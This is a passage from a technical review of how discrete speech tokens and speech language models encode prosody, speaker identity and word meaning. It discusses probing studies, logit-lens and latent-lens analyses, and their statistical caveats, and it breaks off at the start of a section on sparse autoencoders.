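Osakuade and King expect intonation to suffer in the same way as lexical tone, but they did not test this. Vigneaux and Cole tested intonation in the codec Mimi in *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes*. A nuclear tune is the melody from the stressed syllable of the last accented word to the end of the phrase. A standard theory of English intonation describes it with three high or low tones, one on the stressed syllable, one after it and one at the end of the phrase. High-low-low is the typical fall of a statement, and low-high-high is the typical rise of a question.

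Thirty speakers imitated all eight tunes on sentences such as "He modeled Harmony", producing 4,608 recordings. The imitations fell into only five clear groups, so even people don't keep all eight tunes apart. The probe took a weighted average of Mimi's vectors over the final word. The weights could favour the word's beginning or end, so this average could help to tell a rise from a fall, unlike a plain average.

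The best linear probes identified which of eight tunes was used 31% of the time (chance is about 12.5%). With the tunes sorted into five groups, they identified the correct group 45% of the time, while always choosing the largest group would give about 25%. On two-way distinctions, they scored 74% to 89%. Nonlinear probes improved the five-way score by about a quarter but were still far from human performance. The tones at the end of the phrase were easier to identify than the tone on the stressed syllable, which helps to mark a word as new or important. The paper doesn't mention keeping speakers separate between training and test data, so scores for unfamiliar voices could be lower.

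In every comparison, Mimi's second codebook held more information about the tune than its first, which is trained to imitate WavLM. Vigneaux and Cole point out that the benchmark used to evaluate WavLM had only one prosody-related task, emotion recognition.

In *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis*, Vigneaux and Cole (2026) then checked which tokens determine the tune in the audio. They used CSM, a text-to-speech model that runs Mimi with 32 codebooks. For each sentence and voice, they generated one version ending in a full stop and another ending in a question mark. They swapped tokens for the final word between the two versions, decoded the result and measured how far the pitch contour moved, from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete switch).

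Swapping the first codebook's tokens scored 0.00, and swapping those of the other 31 scored 0.99. The second codebook alone scored 0.23, the second to fourth together scored about 0.75, and the second to eighth scored as high as all 31. The eight codebooks that Moshi uses should therefore be enough for this contrast. Fish Audio S2, which uses a different codec, scored 0.09 for the first codebook and 0.91 for the rest. These swaps show which tokens the decoder takes the tune from, but Mimi's first codebook can still hold some information about it, since a probe on that codebook did better than chance.

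Ballier, Saloev and colleagues (2026) seem at first to contradict this in *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* They made 1,029 versions of "He arrived on time" by changing the pitch, length and pitch slope of the last syllable. A classifier that finds the most similar token sequences identified the length 92.3% of the time but the pitch only 15.5%. Ballier and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction codebooks correlate strongly with duration but not with pitch.

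That conclusion is too strong. The pitch ran from 100 to 490 Hz in steps of 10 Hz, so there were 40 possible answers and guessing would be right about 2.5% of the time. An answer 10 Hz off counted as wrong, and the classifier treated any two different tokens as equally different, even if their codebook vectors were nearly identical. The high score for length is unsurprising because longer syllables take up more tokens.

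*Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs* shows that finding pitch in speech tokens depends heavily on the probing method. The study mapped SpeechTokenizer's codebook vectors for a single vowel, coloured them by pitch, and found almost no pattern. It then trained a Transformer to estimate the pitch contour from whole token sequences. The average error was 6.48, presumably in hertz, compared with 4.60 for a similar network given a spectrogram. The tokens therefore held most of the pitch information, but it was not visible in individual codebook vectors. A codec has to preserve pitch to rebuild the voice, whereas nothing in the training of k-means units requires this.

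### Changing the pitch and comparing the tokens

Researchers can test tokens without a probe by altering a recording and checking whether its tokens change. If they don't, the tokens contain no information about the alteration. In *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025) raised the pitch of one word at a time by 15%, a little over two semitones, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. They counted the edits needed to turn the word's old token sequence into the new one, as a percentage of its length. For comparison, they measured the difference between the tokens of two people reading the same sentence, after merging repeated tokens. The table covers three of the four models they tested. Emotion2vec is a version of data2vec trained further on emotional speech.

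| Model and layer | Higher pitch, 100 clusters, % | Higher pitch, 2,000 clusters, % | Other speaker, 100 clusters, % | Other speaker, 2,000 clusters, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, layer 10 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 41.3 | 56.3 |
| HuBERT, layer 12 | 5.9 | 13.4 | 44.4 | 71.0 |
| data2vec, layer 10 | 5.6 | 8.0 | 26.0 | 39.9 |
| data2vec, layer 12 | 13.1 | 11.6 | 46.7 | 48.6 |
| emotion2vec, layer 10 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 39.7 | 47.0 |
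| emotion2vec, layer 12 | 32.4 | 28.5 | 78.5 | 75.0 |

With 100 HuBERT clusters, about 94% of the tokens stayed the same when the pitch rose, even though a listener could easily hear the change. Using more clusters made the tokens more sensitive to pitch, but also to the speaker.

High sensitivity is harder to interpret. A token may change only because its vector was close to the border between two clusters, and the new token may not consistently indicate higher pitch. In the last layer of emotion2vec, for example, tokens change a lot with pitch but even more with the speaker. Layer 10 of emotion2vec with 2,000 clusters looks more useful, because it is more sensitive to pitch than HuBERT and less sensitive to the speaker. Onda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether anyone could extract the prosody from the tokens.

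They did find good evidence that the models register relative pitch. Raising the pitch of one word changed its tokens more than raising the pitch of the whole sentence by the same factor, although the audio within the word was the same in both cases. Only emotion2vec showed the opposite. Sensitivity to relative pitch is useful because stress makes a word stand out from its neighbours. Making a whole sentence louder had almost no effect on the three models other than emotion2vec, probably because they normalise the volume internally.

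Two simple changes to the clustering also helped. Clustering on emotional speech instead of audiobooks raised the pitch figure for HuBERT's tenth layer from 5.9% to 7.1% with 100 clusters, but it also raised sensitivity to the speaker from 41.3% to 47.3%. Averaging the last layer's vectors over 9 or 11 neighbouring frames before making 2,000 clusters increased sensitivity to prosody and reduced sensitivity to the speaker. This may have worked because prosody unfolds over longer stretches than single speech sounds.

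### What tokens reveal about the speaker

In *Probing Discrete Speech Tokens of Spoken Language Models*, Naber, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested the text-to-speech systems CosyVoice2 and SparkTTS. They compared how often each token occurs in, for example, women's and men's speech, and trained classifiers to predict attributes such as gender from the tokens. They also examined how these attributes affect the way the tokens represent speech sounds.

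A difference in token frequencies can be measurable but useless to a classifier identifying the speaker of a short recording. Suppose a token makes up 2% of women's tokens and 1% of men's. At 25 tokens a second, it would appear about 30 times in a minute of a woman's speech and 15 times in a minute of a man's, but usually not at all in a single second of either.

The speaker's gender was recoverable in both systems. In CosyVoice2 the signal was similar across two collections of recordings, and similar in the tokenizer's output and the speech the model generated. In SparkTTS the signal was less consistent between tokenizer output and generated speech, and had more to do with pauses and prosody. *Spark-TTS* (2025) describes separate tokens for content and for global properties such as the voice, but reports that no extra constraint keeps the two apart.

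CosyVoice2's tokens carry gender, which is more surprising because its decoder gets the voice from a speaker embedding and doesn't need gender from the tokens. *Word-Level Emotional Expression Control in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2025) also credits the system with separating content from speaker identity.

Naber and colleagues got weaker and less consistent results for three scales of emotion: valence (how pleasant), arousal (how excited) and dominance (how much in control). They describe these tests as exploratory. The recordings were audiobooks and read sentences, which contain little strong emotion, so the weak results may be due to the data as much as the tokens.

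*Sequential Trajectories and Simultaneous Blending* (2026) reported a more favourable result for acted emotional speech. It turned recordings into CosyVoice 3 tokens and back into audio, and an emotion recogniser's vectors for the original and rebuilt recordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.944. It is hard to tell whether that is high without knowing the similarity between recordings of *different* emotions. And if CosyVoice 3's decoder receives reference speech, as CosyVoice 2's does, some of the emotion may have come from that speech rather than from the tokens.

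In codecs, the voice is mostly in the later codebooks. *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs* maps the tokens of 24 speakers, who hardly form separate groups in SpeechTokenizer's first codebook, separate clearly in the fourth and are somewhat more scattered in the last. In Mimi, Ballier and colleagues found that 31% of the second codebook's tokens occurred only with speakers of one gender, compared with 9% of the first codebook's. Rare tokens inflate these figures, since a token that occurs once can only occur with one gender. With better training, codec tokens can also support speaker verification, which checks whether two recordings come from the same person. In *Text-Independent Speaker Verification Using Discrete Audio Tokens* (2026), systems using these tokens approached the accuracy of models that use spectral features.

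### What a language model gains from the loss

Losing detail can be useful, because a language model that predicts speech has to use capacity to model every difference between its inputs, including background noise. Nguyen, Sagot and Dupoux (2022), in *Are discrete units necessary for Spoken Language Modeling?*, trained models to fill in hidden stretches of audiobooks, using either continuous vectors from a self-supervised model or tokens made by grouping the same vectors into only 50 clusters. One test compared the probabilities each model gave to recordings of a real word and a made-up one, such as "brick" and "blick". The model with tokens as both input and target gave the real word the higher probability 80.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the best model with continuous vectors as both, where chance is 50%. On pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the scores were 59.9%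 and 53.3%.

The tokens did better even though rounding made speech sounds harder to tell apart. The error rate for distinguishing sounds such as "aba" and "apa" rose from 3.4% to 6.4% within one speaker, and from 4.2% to 8.2% across speakers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that rounding helps the model focus on language by removing linguistically irrelevant information.

Their later experiments complicate this explanation. The continuous models had taken their inputs and targets from the same layer, which made the prediction task too easy and led to overfitting. With continuous inputs from an earlier layer and tokens as targets, the word score rose to 77.2%, close to the fully discrete model's. There is also no sign that rounding mainly removes the voice, since changing speakers increased the error by 23% before rounding and by 29% after. Since none of the language tests needed prosody,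 the study can't show whether removing it does any harm.

Tokens lose their advantage in tasks where a model has to recognise or classify speech. *DASB* (2026), a benchmark covering speech, music and other sound, finds that discrete tokens still perform worse than continuous features and are less robust.

### Tokenizers that try to keep prosody

Onda, Futami and colleagues (2026), in *Phonological Tokenizer*, try to keep the words and the prosody while dropping the voice. They start from WavLM and 2,000 clusters, then adjust both at once. Ordinary k-means makes this difficult because a choice of the nearest centre changes in jumps, so they use a differentiable version that lets training move the centres gradually. The training loss has two parts:

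$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{recognition}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{reconstruction}}.$$

The first part rewards tokens from which a speech recogniser can produce the transcript, and the second rewards tokens from which a synthesiser can rebuild the audio, including its prosody. The synthesiser also receives a speaker embedding, which reduces the training incentive to encode the voice in the tokens. The main version uses $\alpha = 0.1$ and needs only 44 hours of additional speech.

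The team trained the same kinds of recogniser and classifier on several sets of tokens. They used only the first codebook from SpeechTokenizer, and WavTokenizer is a codec with a single codebook. In the emotion test, new speakers said the same sentences with different emotions, so the classifier could not identify the emotion from the words.

| Tokens | Word errors, clean / harder speech, % | Emotion accuracy, % | Speaker accuracy, % |
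|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM with ordinary k-means | 4.3 / 7.1 | 41.7 | 27.7 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 9.3 / 23.5 | 39.2 | 29.1 |
| WavTokenizer | 96.7 / 96.8 | 24.2 | 82.7 |
| Recognition loss only | 4.0 / 7.0 | 41.7 | 20.6 |
| Reconstruction loss only | 10.4 / 27.7 | 40.0 | 49.0 |
| Phonological Tokenizer | 4.6 / 8.5 | 51.7 | 29.5 |

The new tokens scored ten points higher on emotion than the ordinary WavLM tokens and slightly lower on words. Both carry 548 bits a second, so the gain comes from using those bits differently. When expressive speech was converted to another voice, the correlation between the original and output pitch also rose from 0.38 to 0.54. Putting more weight on reconstruction helped only up to a point, with emotion accuracy peaking at $\alpha = 0.3$.

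The tokens keep a good deal of the speaker's voice. Speaker identification from them reached 29.5% accuracy on VoxCeleb1, a test set with more than 1,200 speakers, where guessing would be right less than 0.1% of the time. Onda, Futami and their colleagues, however, interpret the low speaker scores as a sign that the tokens contain minimal information about the speaker.

Like the probe's failure on EnCodec, WavTokenizer's word error rate of nearly 97% does not show that the words are missing from its tokens. When the team rebuilt audiobook speech from the same kind of tokens, the recogniser Whisper transcribed it with an error rate of only 2.7%. The recogniser trained directly on the tokens had failed to learn to decode them, and WavTokenizer's score of 24.2% on emotion may have a similar cause.

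The team also trained language models on each set of tokens and tested whether they gave a higher probability to recordings with a consistent sentiment than to recordings in which it changed. The ordinary WavLM tokens did best, with 80.5%, and the Phonological Tokenizer came second, with 67.5%. The tokens that made emotion easier to classify did not produce a language model that was better at detecting changes in sentiment. The paper notes this conflict but doesn't explain it.

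## Does meaning appear inside the language model that reads the tokens?

Even if speech tokens encode mostly sound, a language model may add word meaning as it combines them, especially if it began as a text model. Researchers look for this meaning in the model's hidden states with linear probes and with the logit lens and latent lens, which need no labelled examples.

### The logit lens and the latent lens

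A language model's output layer normally turns only the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same output layer to earlier states. For the hidden state $h_i^{(\ell)}$ at position $i$ and layer $\ell$, the probability of token $x$ is

$$p^{(\ell)}(x \mid i) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{(\ell)})\right)_x,$$

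where Norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output layer and $W_{\text{out}}$ has one row per token.

Suppose a model has only three tokens: the written words "cold" and "gold" and the speech token 417. Their output rows are (1, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 3). Leaving out the rescaling, a middle-layer state of (3, 0) gives them scores of 3, 1.5 and 0, so "cold" gets 79% of the probability. If the last layer's state is (1, 1), the scores are 1, 0.5 and 3, and token 417 gets 82%. The model outputs a speech token, but a written word scores highest when the lens is applied to the middle layer.

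Training fits the output layer only to the last hidden state. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how text models choose between writing systems, warns that readings can be poorly calibrated in early layers and restricts its analysis to the last ten layers. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never rank first.

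The output layer is also built to predict what comes next, but a state may represent something else. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) show this with a model that processes images. For an image patch containing the written word "couch", the logit lens returned "potato".

The latent lens, an alternative to the logit lens, compares a hidden state with other hidden states. It uses a stored set of states that the language model computed for the words in about three million image captions. For each image patch, it finds the stored states with the highest cosine similarity to the patch's state. Across 15 models, an automated judge found 68% of patches interpretable with the latent lens, compared with 24% with the logit lens and 32% when comparing states with the model's input vectors for words. A low logit-lens score can therefore result from an unsuitable lens even when the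 state contains meaning.

The version that researchers have applied to speech language models is simpler. It averages a word's states over many written sentences, separately at each layer, and ranks words by

$$s_w = \cos\left(h_i^{(\ell)},\ \bar r_w^{(\ell)}\right),$$

where $\bar r_w^{(\ell)}$ is the average for word $w$. Averaging merges a river bank with a savings bank. The simpler version can show that a spoken word resembles its written form, but it can't show which sense the model has settled on.

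### Spoken words as text in the middle layers

In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) applied both lenses and a linear probe to models built on Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The models receive self-supervised units from a version of HuBERT with 500 clusters. Their training data combines speech, text, and interleaved sequences that switch between the two within a sentence. In the interleaved sequences, stretches of speech average ten words and cover about 30% of the words.

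Each word in an interleaved sequence occurs either as speech or as text, never both. If only "cold in" is speech in "it's cold in here", the model has to predict the written "here" after the spoken "cold in". Treating the spoken words like their written forms would help, because the original text model can already predict what tends to follow the written words. The models are trained only to predict the next token, so they aren't directly rewarded for transcribing speech. But the training data does contain indirect information about how speech and text correspond, because a speech recogniser's time-aligned transcripts determine where each sequence switches between them.

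Sternberg and colleagues first added up the probability that the logit lens gives to all speech tokens and to all text tokens. For spoken input to the Llama model with one third interleaved data, there were three stages:

| Layers | Tokens with most of the probability |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Speech |
| 2–25 | Text |
| 26–28 | Speech |

With written input, the probability stayed mostly on text tokens throughout. The middle stage is unlikely to come from the much larger text vocabulary alone, because counting only the 200 most probable tokens gave the same three stages. Vocabulary size was a concern because, with 100,000 text tokens and 500 speech tokens, a lens that gave every token the same probability would put 99.5% on text.

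To check whether the text tokens were related to what the speaker said, Sternberg and colleagues tested whether the spoken word was among the ten highest-ranked candidates. They used 300 recordings from each of seven collections of natural speech, and 282 synthesised prompts such as "The capital of France is". The figures in brackets in the table show how often other words of similar frequency passed the same test. For the logit lens, Sternberg and colleagues plot these control scores and describe them as substantially lower than the scores for the spoken words.

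| Model and share of interleaved data | Speech | Logit lens, % | Latent lens, % | Linear probe, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, one third | Natural | 71.7 | 40.3 (6.3) | 89.4 (8.2) |
| Llama 3.2, one third | Synthesised | 61.9 | 68.1 (14.8) | 87.7 (9.3) |
| Llama 3.2, two thirds | Natural | 57.7 | 51.7 (6.8) | 87.7 (10.6) |
| Llama 3.2, two thirds | Synthesised | 49.0 | 71.9 (16.0) | 81.7 (13.1) |
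| Qwen 2.5, one third | Natural | 40.8 | 43.6 (5.7) | 88.0 (2.9) |
| Qwen 2.5, one third | Synthesised | 32.9 | 58.7 (15.7) | 87.1 (3.5) |

The probe's scores hardly differ between models, while the logit lens's scores range from 33% to 72%. All three models seem to encode word identity about equally well, but they differ in how closely the encoding matches their text output. The columns are not fully comparable because the methods choose from different sets of candidates. The logit lens ranks the whole vocabulary, the probe chooses among the 10,000 most frequent text tokens and any test words missing from them, and the latent lens ranks only the test words and a set of distractors.

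The language models' familiarity with the speech doesn't seem to explain the result, though it could have helped on five of the seven natural collections, which also supplied training data. On the other two, VCTK and Flickr8k, the probe scored 97.4% and 87.5% with the first Llama model, and the latent lens did better than its average for natural speech.

The logit lens also shows intermediate guesses. While the model processes "teacher", the lens gives "tea", then "teach", then "teacher". "White" starts as "why", and "Pakistan" starts as "pack". Sometimes the reading settles on the wrong word, as when "lime" becomes "line". These are errors of sound, whereas reading "lime" as "lemon" would suggest a confusion of meaning. The examples were selected, so they don't show how common such errors are.

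### How much of the score could be chance?

A word counts as recovered if it reaches the top ten at any of its positions, in any layer. If $S(w)$ is the set of positions that word $w$ spans and $D$ is the set of tested words, the score is

$$\text{Recall@10} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{w \in D}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\,\ell,\ i \in S(w):\ w \in \text{top ten at } (i,\ell)\right].$$

For a word that the text tokenizer splits into pieces, only the first piece has to appear.

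This rule gives each word many chances. A word that spans 12 positions in a model with 28 layers has 336. If an unrelated word had an independent 0.1% chance of reaching the top ten each time, it would count as recovered with a probability of

$$1 - 0.999^{336} \approx 0.29.$$

The median word in the study spans only six positions, which lowers this figure to 15%. A random word from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have a 0.01% chance of appearing in each list, rather than 0.1%, and would score about 3% even with 12 positions. But common words appear in these lists far more often than a random word would.

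The chances are also correlated, because each layer makes a limited change to the state it receives and neighbouring positions share most of their context. A word with a 0.1% chance of appearing in each of 336 lists appears in 0.34 of them on average, however strongly the lists are correlated. But if appearances come in blocks of ten, there are a tenth as many blocks as appearances, and the chance of at least one appearance falls from 29% to about 3%. Correlation therefore makes a word less likely to pass the rule by chance than the simple calculation suggests, but it doesn't prevent false matches for a word such as "the", which the model may rank highly almost everywhere.

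The frequency-matched words are therefore more informative than any formula. Sternberg and colleagues scored 20 of them for each spoken word, using the same rule. The matched words' scores reflect both correlation and word frequency, and they are far below those of the spoken words. With the first Llama model on natural speech, the latent lens recovers 40.3% of spoken words and 6.3% of matched ones.

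The control is weaker for the most common words. It excludes every word in the test set, which probably includes most very common words. If too few candidates remain at a given frequency, the procedure uses words of other frequencies, which for "the" can only be rarer. Three of the five words in "The capital of France is" are very common ("the", "of" and "is").

The spoken word may also be predictable from the words before it. After "the capital", "of" is a good guess before anyone says it. Restricting the logit lens to a single position per word helps to check this:

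| Positions that count, Llama 3.2 with one third interleaved data | Top ten in any layer, % |
|---|---|
| Any position in the word | 61.7 |
| Last quarter of the word | 38.6 |
| Last position | 33.9 |
| First position | 9.2 |

The score rises from 9.2% at the word's first position to 33.9% at its last. If prediction from context explained most of the score, the two figures would be close. The rise shows that the model needs to receive most of the word, although badly placed word boundaries could also lower the first figure. In layers where the logit lens finds the word, it appears at only one or two positions 82% of the time. Of the words that reach the top ten at all, 38% stay there for at least five consecutive layers.

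The linear probe's 89.4% needs a further check because the tables include no score for a probe on an untrained model or at layer zero, the input to the first layer. At layer zero, the vector depends only on the current speech token, so a probe amounts to a table with 500 rows. For a token that usually occurs in a "k" sound, the probe could list ten common words containing that sound. If the speaker said "could", the list might well include that word but not a control word of similar frequency, such as "would". The frequency control therefore can't rule out a probe that combines a single sound with word frequency. Such a probe could make up to 60 guesses per layer, ten at each of six positions, so it might score well above the control. It is unlikely to reach 89.4% on running speech, but a layer-zero score would show how much of that figure is due to the language model.

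### Which training produces the transcription

Sternberg and colleagues also trained versions of the Llama model with different starting points and training data. All except the speech-only version were also trained on ordinary text. The team tested each version on the synthesised prompts, using the logit lens to get the scores below.

| Starting point | Interleaved data | Spoken word, top 1, % | Top 10, % | Top 30, % | Answer to the prompt, top 10, % |
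|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text model, published version | One third | 37.19 | 61.88 | 73.75 | 41.60 |
| Text model, new version | One third | 32.66 | 48.75 | 61.56 | 26.40 |
| Text model | Two thirds | 27.34 | 49.06 | 65.00 | 24.00 |
| Text model | Five sixths | 0.00 | 2.66 | 17.03 | 4.00 |
| Text model | None | 0.16 | 3.75 | 18.91 | 0.00 |
| Text model, speech only | None | 0.00 | 0.16 | 2.81 | 0.00 |
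| Random | None | 0.00 | 5.78 | 25.31 | 4.80 |
| Random | One third | 0.00 | 2.19 | 15.62 | 7.20 |

The effect is strong only when the model both starts from a text model and is trained with interleaving. The top-ten score drops from 48.75% to 3.75% without interleaving, and to 2.19% with random initial weights. The two versions with the same recipe differ by 13 points, so small gaps in the table mean little, but these drops are much larger.

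The top-30 scores can easily mislead because the criterion is lenient. A randomly initialised model with no interleaved data reaches 25%, yet never ranks the spoken word first. The best evidence for transcription is in the top-1 column, where the five weak models score between 0% and 0.16% and the three strong ones between 27% and 37%.

The comparison with a randomly initialised model is limited by how little data the models were trained on. Each model trained for 20,000 steps on batches of 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or at most 1.3 billion tokens. That is very little for a 3-billion-parameter network to learn English from, especially since some of the tokens are speech. The comparison shows that starting from a text model was necessary with this amount of training. A randomly initialised model might develop the same effect with far more text and interleaved data.

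It is also unclear why a mixture with five sixths interleaved data does so much worse than one with two thirds. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that too much interleaving leaves too little speech-only and text-only data, or shifts the training data too far. But the table has only one score for this mixture, so another training run is needed to check that the collapse is not an accident.

All eight rows measure alignment with the text vocabulary. A model that scores 3.75% may still represent spoken words in a form that its output layer does not translate into text. For example, Huo and Dunbar could read the current word from HuBERT's frames, although HuBERT has no text vocabulary. Running the linear probe on the weak models would show whether interleaving helps a model identify words or mainly helps it represent them the same way as text.

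### Next words and answers

The same tests can be run on words the speaker has not yet said. With the first Llama model on natural speech, the next word was in the top ten in 27.1% of cases with the logit lens, 20.0% with the latent lens and 57.4% with a separate linear probe. The matched words scored 6.4% with the latent lens and 6.7% with the probe. Next-word scores should be lower than current-word scores, since "United" could be followed by "Kingdom" or "States".

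The probe's next-word average somewhat overstates how well it does on speech collections it wasn't trained on, because the average includes People's Speech, which Sternberg and colleagues used to train it. The probe reached 70.9% on that collection and between 39.4% and 57.6% on the other six.

*Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) reports similar anticipation in a model that listens and speaks at the same time. As the user says "explain their pros and cons", the logit lens returns "own" and "pro" at "their", and "con" and "cons" at "and". A model familiar with the stock phrase could predict "cons" after "pros and" without understanding either word.

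Factual prompts are a better test because the model has to combine several words and draw on knowledge from text, not just recognise each word. After "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the logit lens finds "London", which nobody has spoken. In the published Llama model, the right answer was in the top ten for 41.6% of prompts and ranked first for 23.2%.

The top-ten figure also needs careful interpretation because one group of prompts asks which day follows another, and a list of ten has room for all seven days. A model could get all of these prompts right by listing the days, without identifying which one comes next. Frequency-matched words don't control for this because they exclude the other answers, but scoring wrong answers from the same category would. Even so, listing days in response to a question about days would show that the model had processed some of the question's meaning.

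Sternberg and colleagues found that the model doesn't consistently transcribe a word before predicting what follows. The transcribed word and the prediction can be readable at the same time, so the middle layers don't work like a speech recogniser that finishes before a text model starts.

### Does transcription help the model to recall facts?

To test whether transcription correlates with knowledge, Sternberg and colleagues paired each true statement with a false one from the same category, such as "The color of a banana is yellow" and "The color of a banana is red". A model was right if it gave the spoken true statement a higher probability than the false one. Across models, this accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the top-ten score for current words and 0.65 with the score for next words.

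A correlation like this can arise even if transcription doesn't help. The models differ in size, starting point, data and amount of training, and a better-trained model would tend to do better on both measures. The reported p-values are consistent with a sample of 14 models, and the training comparison includes five with almost no transcription. If those five also did worst on facts, the expected correlation would be 0.69 even if the two scores were unrelated within the five and within the other nine. The result may therefore show little more than that some training recipes work and others don't.

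Sternberg and colleagues describe the finding as an association and note that they did not intervene on any model. To test for cause, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken the transcription in one model without changing anything else in it, and see whether the model's factual accuracy changes.

### Models that take in continuous vectors

In continuous-input audio models, a small network called the modality adapter converts the audio encoder's output into vectors of the size the language model takes as input. The adapter's output may therefore already be close to text before it reaches the language model's first layer.

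Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, tested this in three models, SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal-Instruct. For each adapter vector $q$, they looked up the nearest entry in the language model's table of input vectors $E$, after subtracting the table's mean $m$ from both:

$$\alpha = \arg\max_i \cos(q - m,\ E_i - m).$$

They used up to 1,000 recordings in each of 12 languages and classified each word by the text tokens nearest to its vector. A word counted as transcribed if one of these tokens matched it exactly, and as translated if one matched its translation. If neither matched, the word counted as semantic if a token was close enough to it in a set of multilingual word vectors, and as phonetic if the tokens contained more than half of its speech sounds in order.

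In the French sentence "il est mort à osaka mardi" (he died in Osaka on Tuesday), "mort" was near its translation, "died", and "mardi" was near "Sunday", a different day of the week. In both cases the text token is related to the spoken word by meaning, unlike in the confusion of "lime" with "line".

In SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, most of the decipherable content was a translation or a related word, usually in English, even for languages that the models' own speech training did not cover. Qwen2-Audio also had many Chinese tokens. Phi-4's tokens were also mostly English, but they tended to spell out the sound. For example, the French "mari" (husband) was near "mixtures", "aris" and "ari".

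Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest that the encoder's training explains the difference. SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio use encoders from Whisper, which was trained to transcribe speech and translate it into English, while Phi-4's encoder was trained only to transcribe. This explanation is plausible, partly because SALMONN sometimes translated when asked to transcribe. But the three models also differ in their language models, adapters and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

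The sorting method favours meaning over sound because it checks for phonetic content only after every other test has failed. It could also explain at most about half the words, depending on the model and language. The rest may contain information that this method misses. In Krojer and colleagues' image models, the latent lens made more than twice as many patches interpretable as comparison with input vectors did.

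The researchers also used linear probes and a test of sentence similarity. For the similarity test, they averaged each sentence's vectors and compared the cosine similarities between sentences with human judgements of how similar the sentences are in meaning. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Vectors from | Speech sounds, % | Words, % | Agreement on sentence similarity |
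|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | Whisper encoder | 84.3 | 52.9 | 0.47 |
| SALMONN | Adapter | 69.7 | 38.8 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Encoder | 84.3 | 78.3 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Adapter | 74.2 | 69.7 | 0.13 |
| Phi-4 | Encoder | 30.8 | 12.3 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4 | Adapter | 32.4 | 32.3 | 0.54 |

Word identification and sentence similarity do not always improve together. In SALMONN, words become harder to identify as sentence similarity improves, and Qwen2-Audio has the best word scores but the worst agreement with human judgements. Phi-4's adapter vectors lie near text tokens that spell out sounds, yet Phi-4 has the largest gain in sentence similarity, so "phonetic" describes the nearest tokens but not everything in the vectors. Sentences with similar meanings often share words, however, so part of the similarity score may come from word identity.

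Text also appears at a different depth inside the language model. Billa's logit-lens readings of Ultravox, another continuous-input model, contained almost no words from the transcript before layer 16, and the share peaked at 34% at the last layer he examined. Ultravox outputs text, so it doesn't need to move away from the text vocabulary afterward. But Sternberg and colleagues' models have to output speech tokens, and their transcription peaks before the final layers and then drops sharply. The percentages are not comparable, because Billa measured how many of the decoded tokens were in the transcript, not how many spoken words reached a top-ten list.

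### Is a word in text form a meaning?

Sternberg and colleagues' main test measures only word identity. It requires an exact match, so if a speaker says "cold" and the lens returns "chilly", that counts as a failure. A model that represented meaning perfectly but didn't keep track of the exact words would score badly, while an ordinary speech recogniser would score very well without representing what the words mean.

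There is a good argument that linking a spoken word to its written form gives the model access to the word's meaning. A text model has learned to associate "cold" with winter, coats and "chilly". If the state for the spoken word is close enough to the state for the written one, the later layers can use the same associations. The latent lens supports this more directly than the logit lens, because it compares the spoken word with states that the model computes while reading text. "London" is even stronger evidence, because the model reaches it through what the spoken words refer to.

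But the match between speech and text is only partial. The latent lens finds the right word in its top ten for 40% of natural speech, and a representation can be closer to the right word than to any other while still being far from it. Sternberg and colleagues point out that if these models work in text, they should do about as well with speech as with text, but they do worse. Errors in the internal transcription, the computation it takes up, and the length of speech sequences could all contribute.

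A lens that returns words can also miss much of what the model has computed. In Billa's test, a separate copy of Llama answered only 33% of five-option commonsense questions correctly from the words decoded inside Ultravox, while Ultravox itself answered 67% correctly. Guessing would give 20%. Ultravox's states must have held more information about the questions than the copy could recover from those words.

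The evidence therefore strongly supports the claim that these language models represent word identity, and it supports some use of meaning when they complete facts. Whether they represent lexical meaning at the spoken word itself remains largely untested. Choi and colleagues' comparison of "dog", "dig" and "puppy" could test this if it were run on the hidden states of an interleaved model, layer by layer. If transcribing a word internally also adds its meaning, "puppy" should become closer to "dog" than "dig" is somewhere between layers 2 and 25. If "dig" stays closer throughout, a text-like state for "dog" may still support a correct answer about dogs, but the meaning would have to come from later layers and positions.

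## Can sparse autoencoders find meaningful features in speech models?

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions from a model's hidden states, without labels, and rewrites each state as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then check when each direction, called a feature, is active and try to name it. If a speech model represents what words mean, one of its features might be active for "dog" and "puppy" but not for "dig". This method is not limited to properties that someone has labelled beforehand, as a linear probe is, or to tokens from the model's vocabulary, as the logit lens is.

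### More features than dimensions

The individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) gives this as the main motivation for sparse autoencoders. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers but has to represent three properties:

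| Property | Direction |
|---|---|
| The vowel "a" | (1, 0) |
| Laughter | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Rising pitch | (−0.6, −0.8) |

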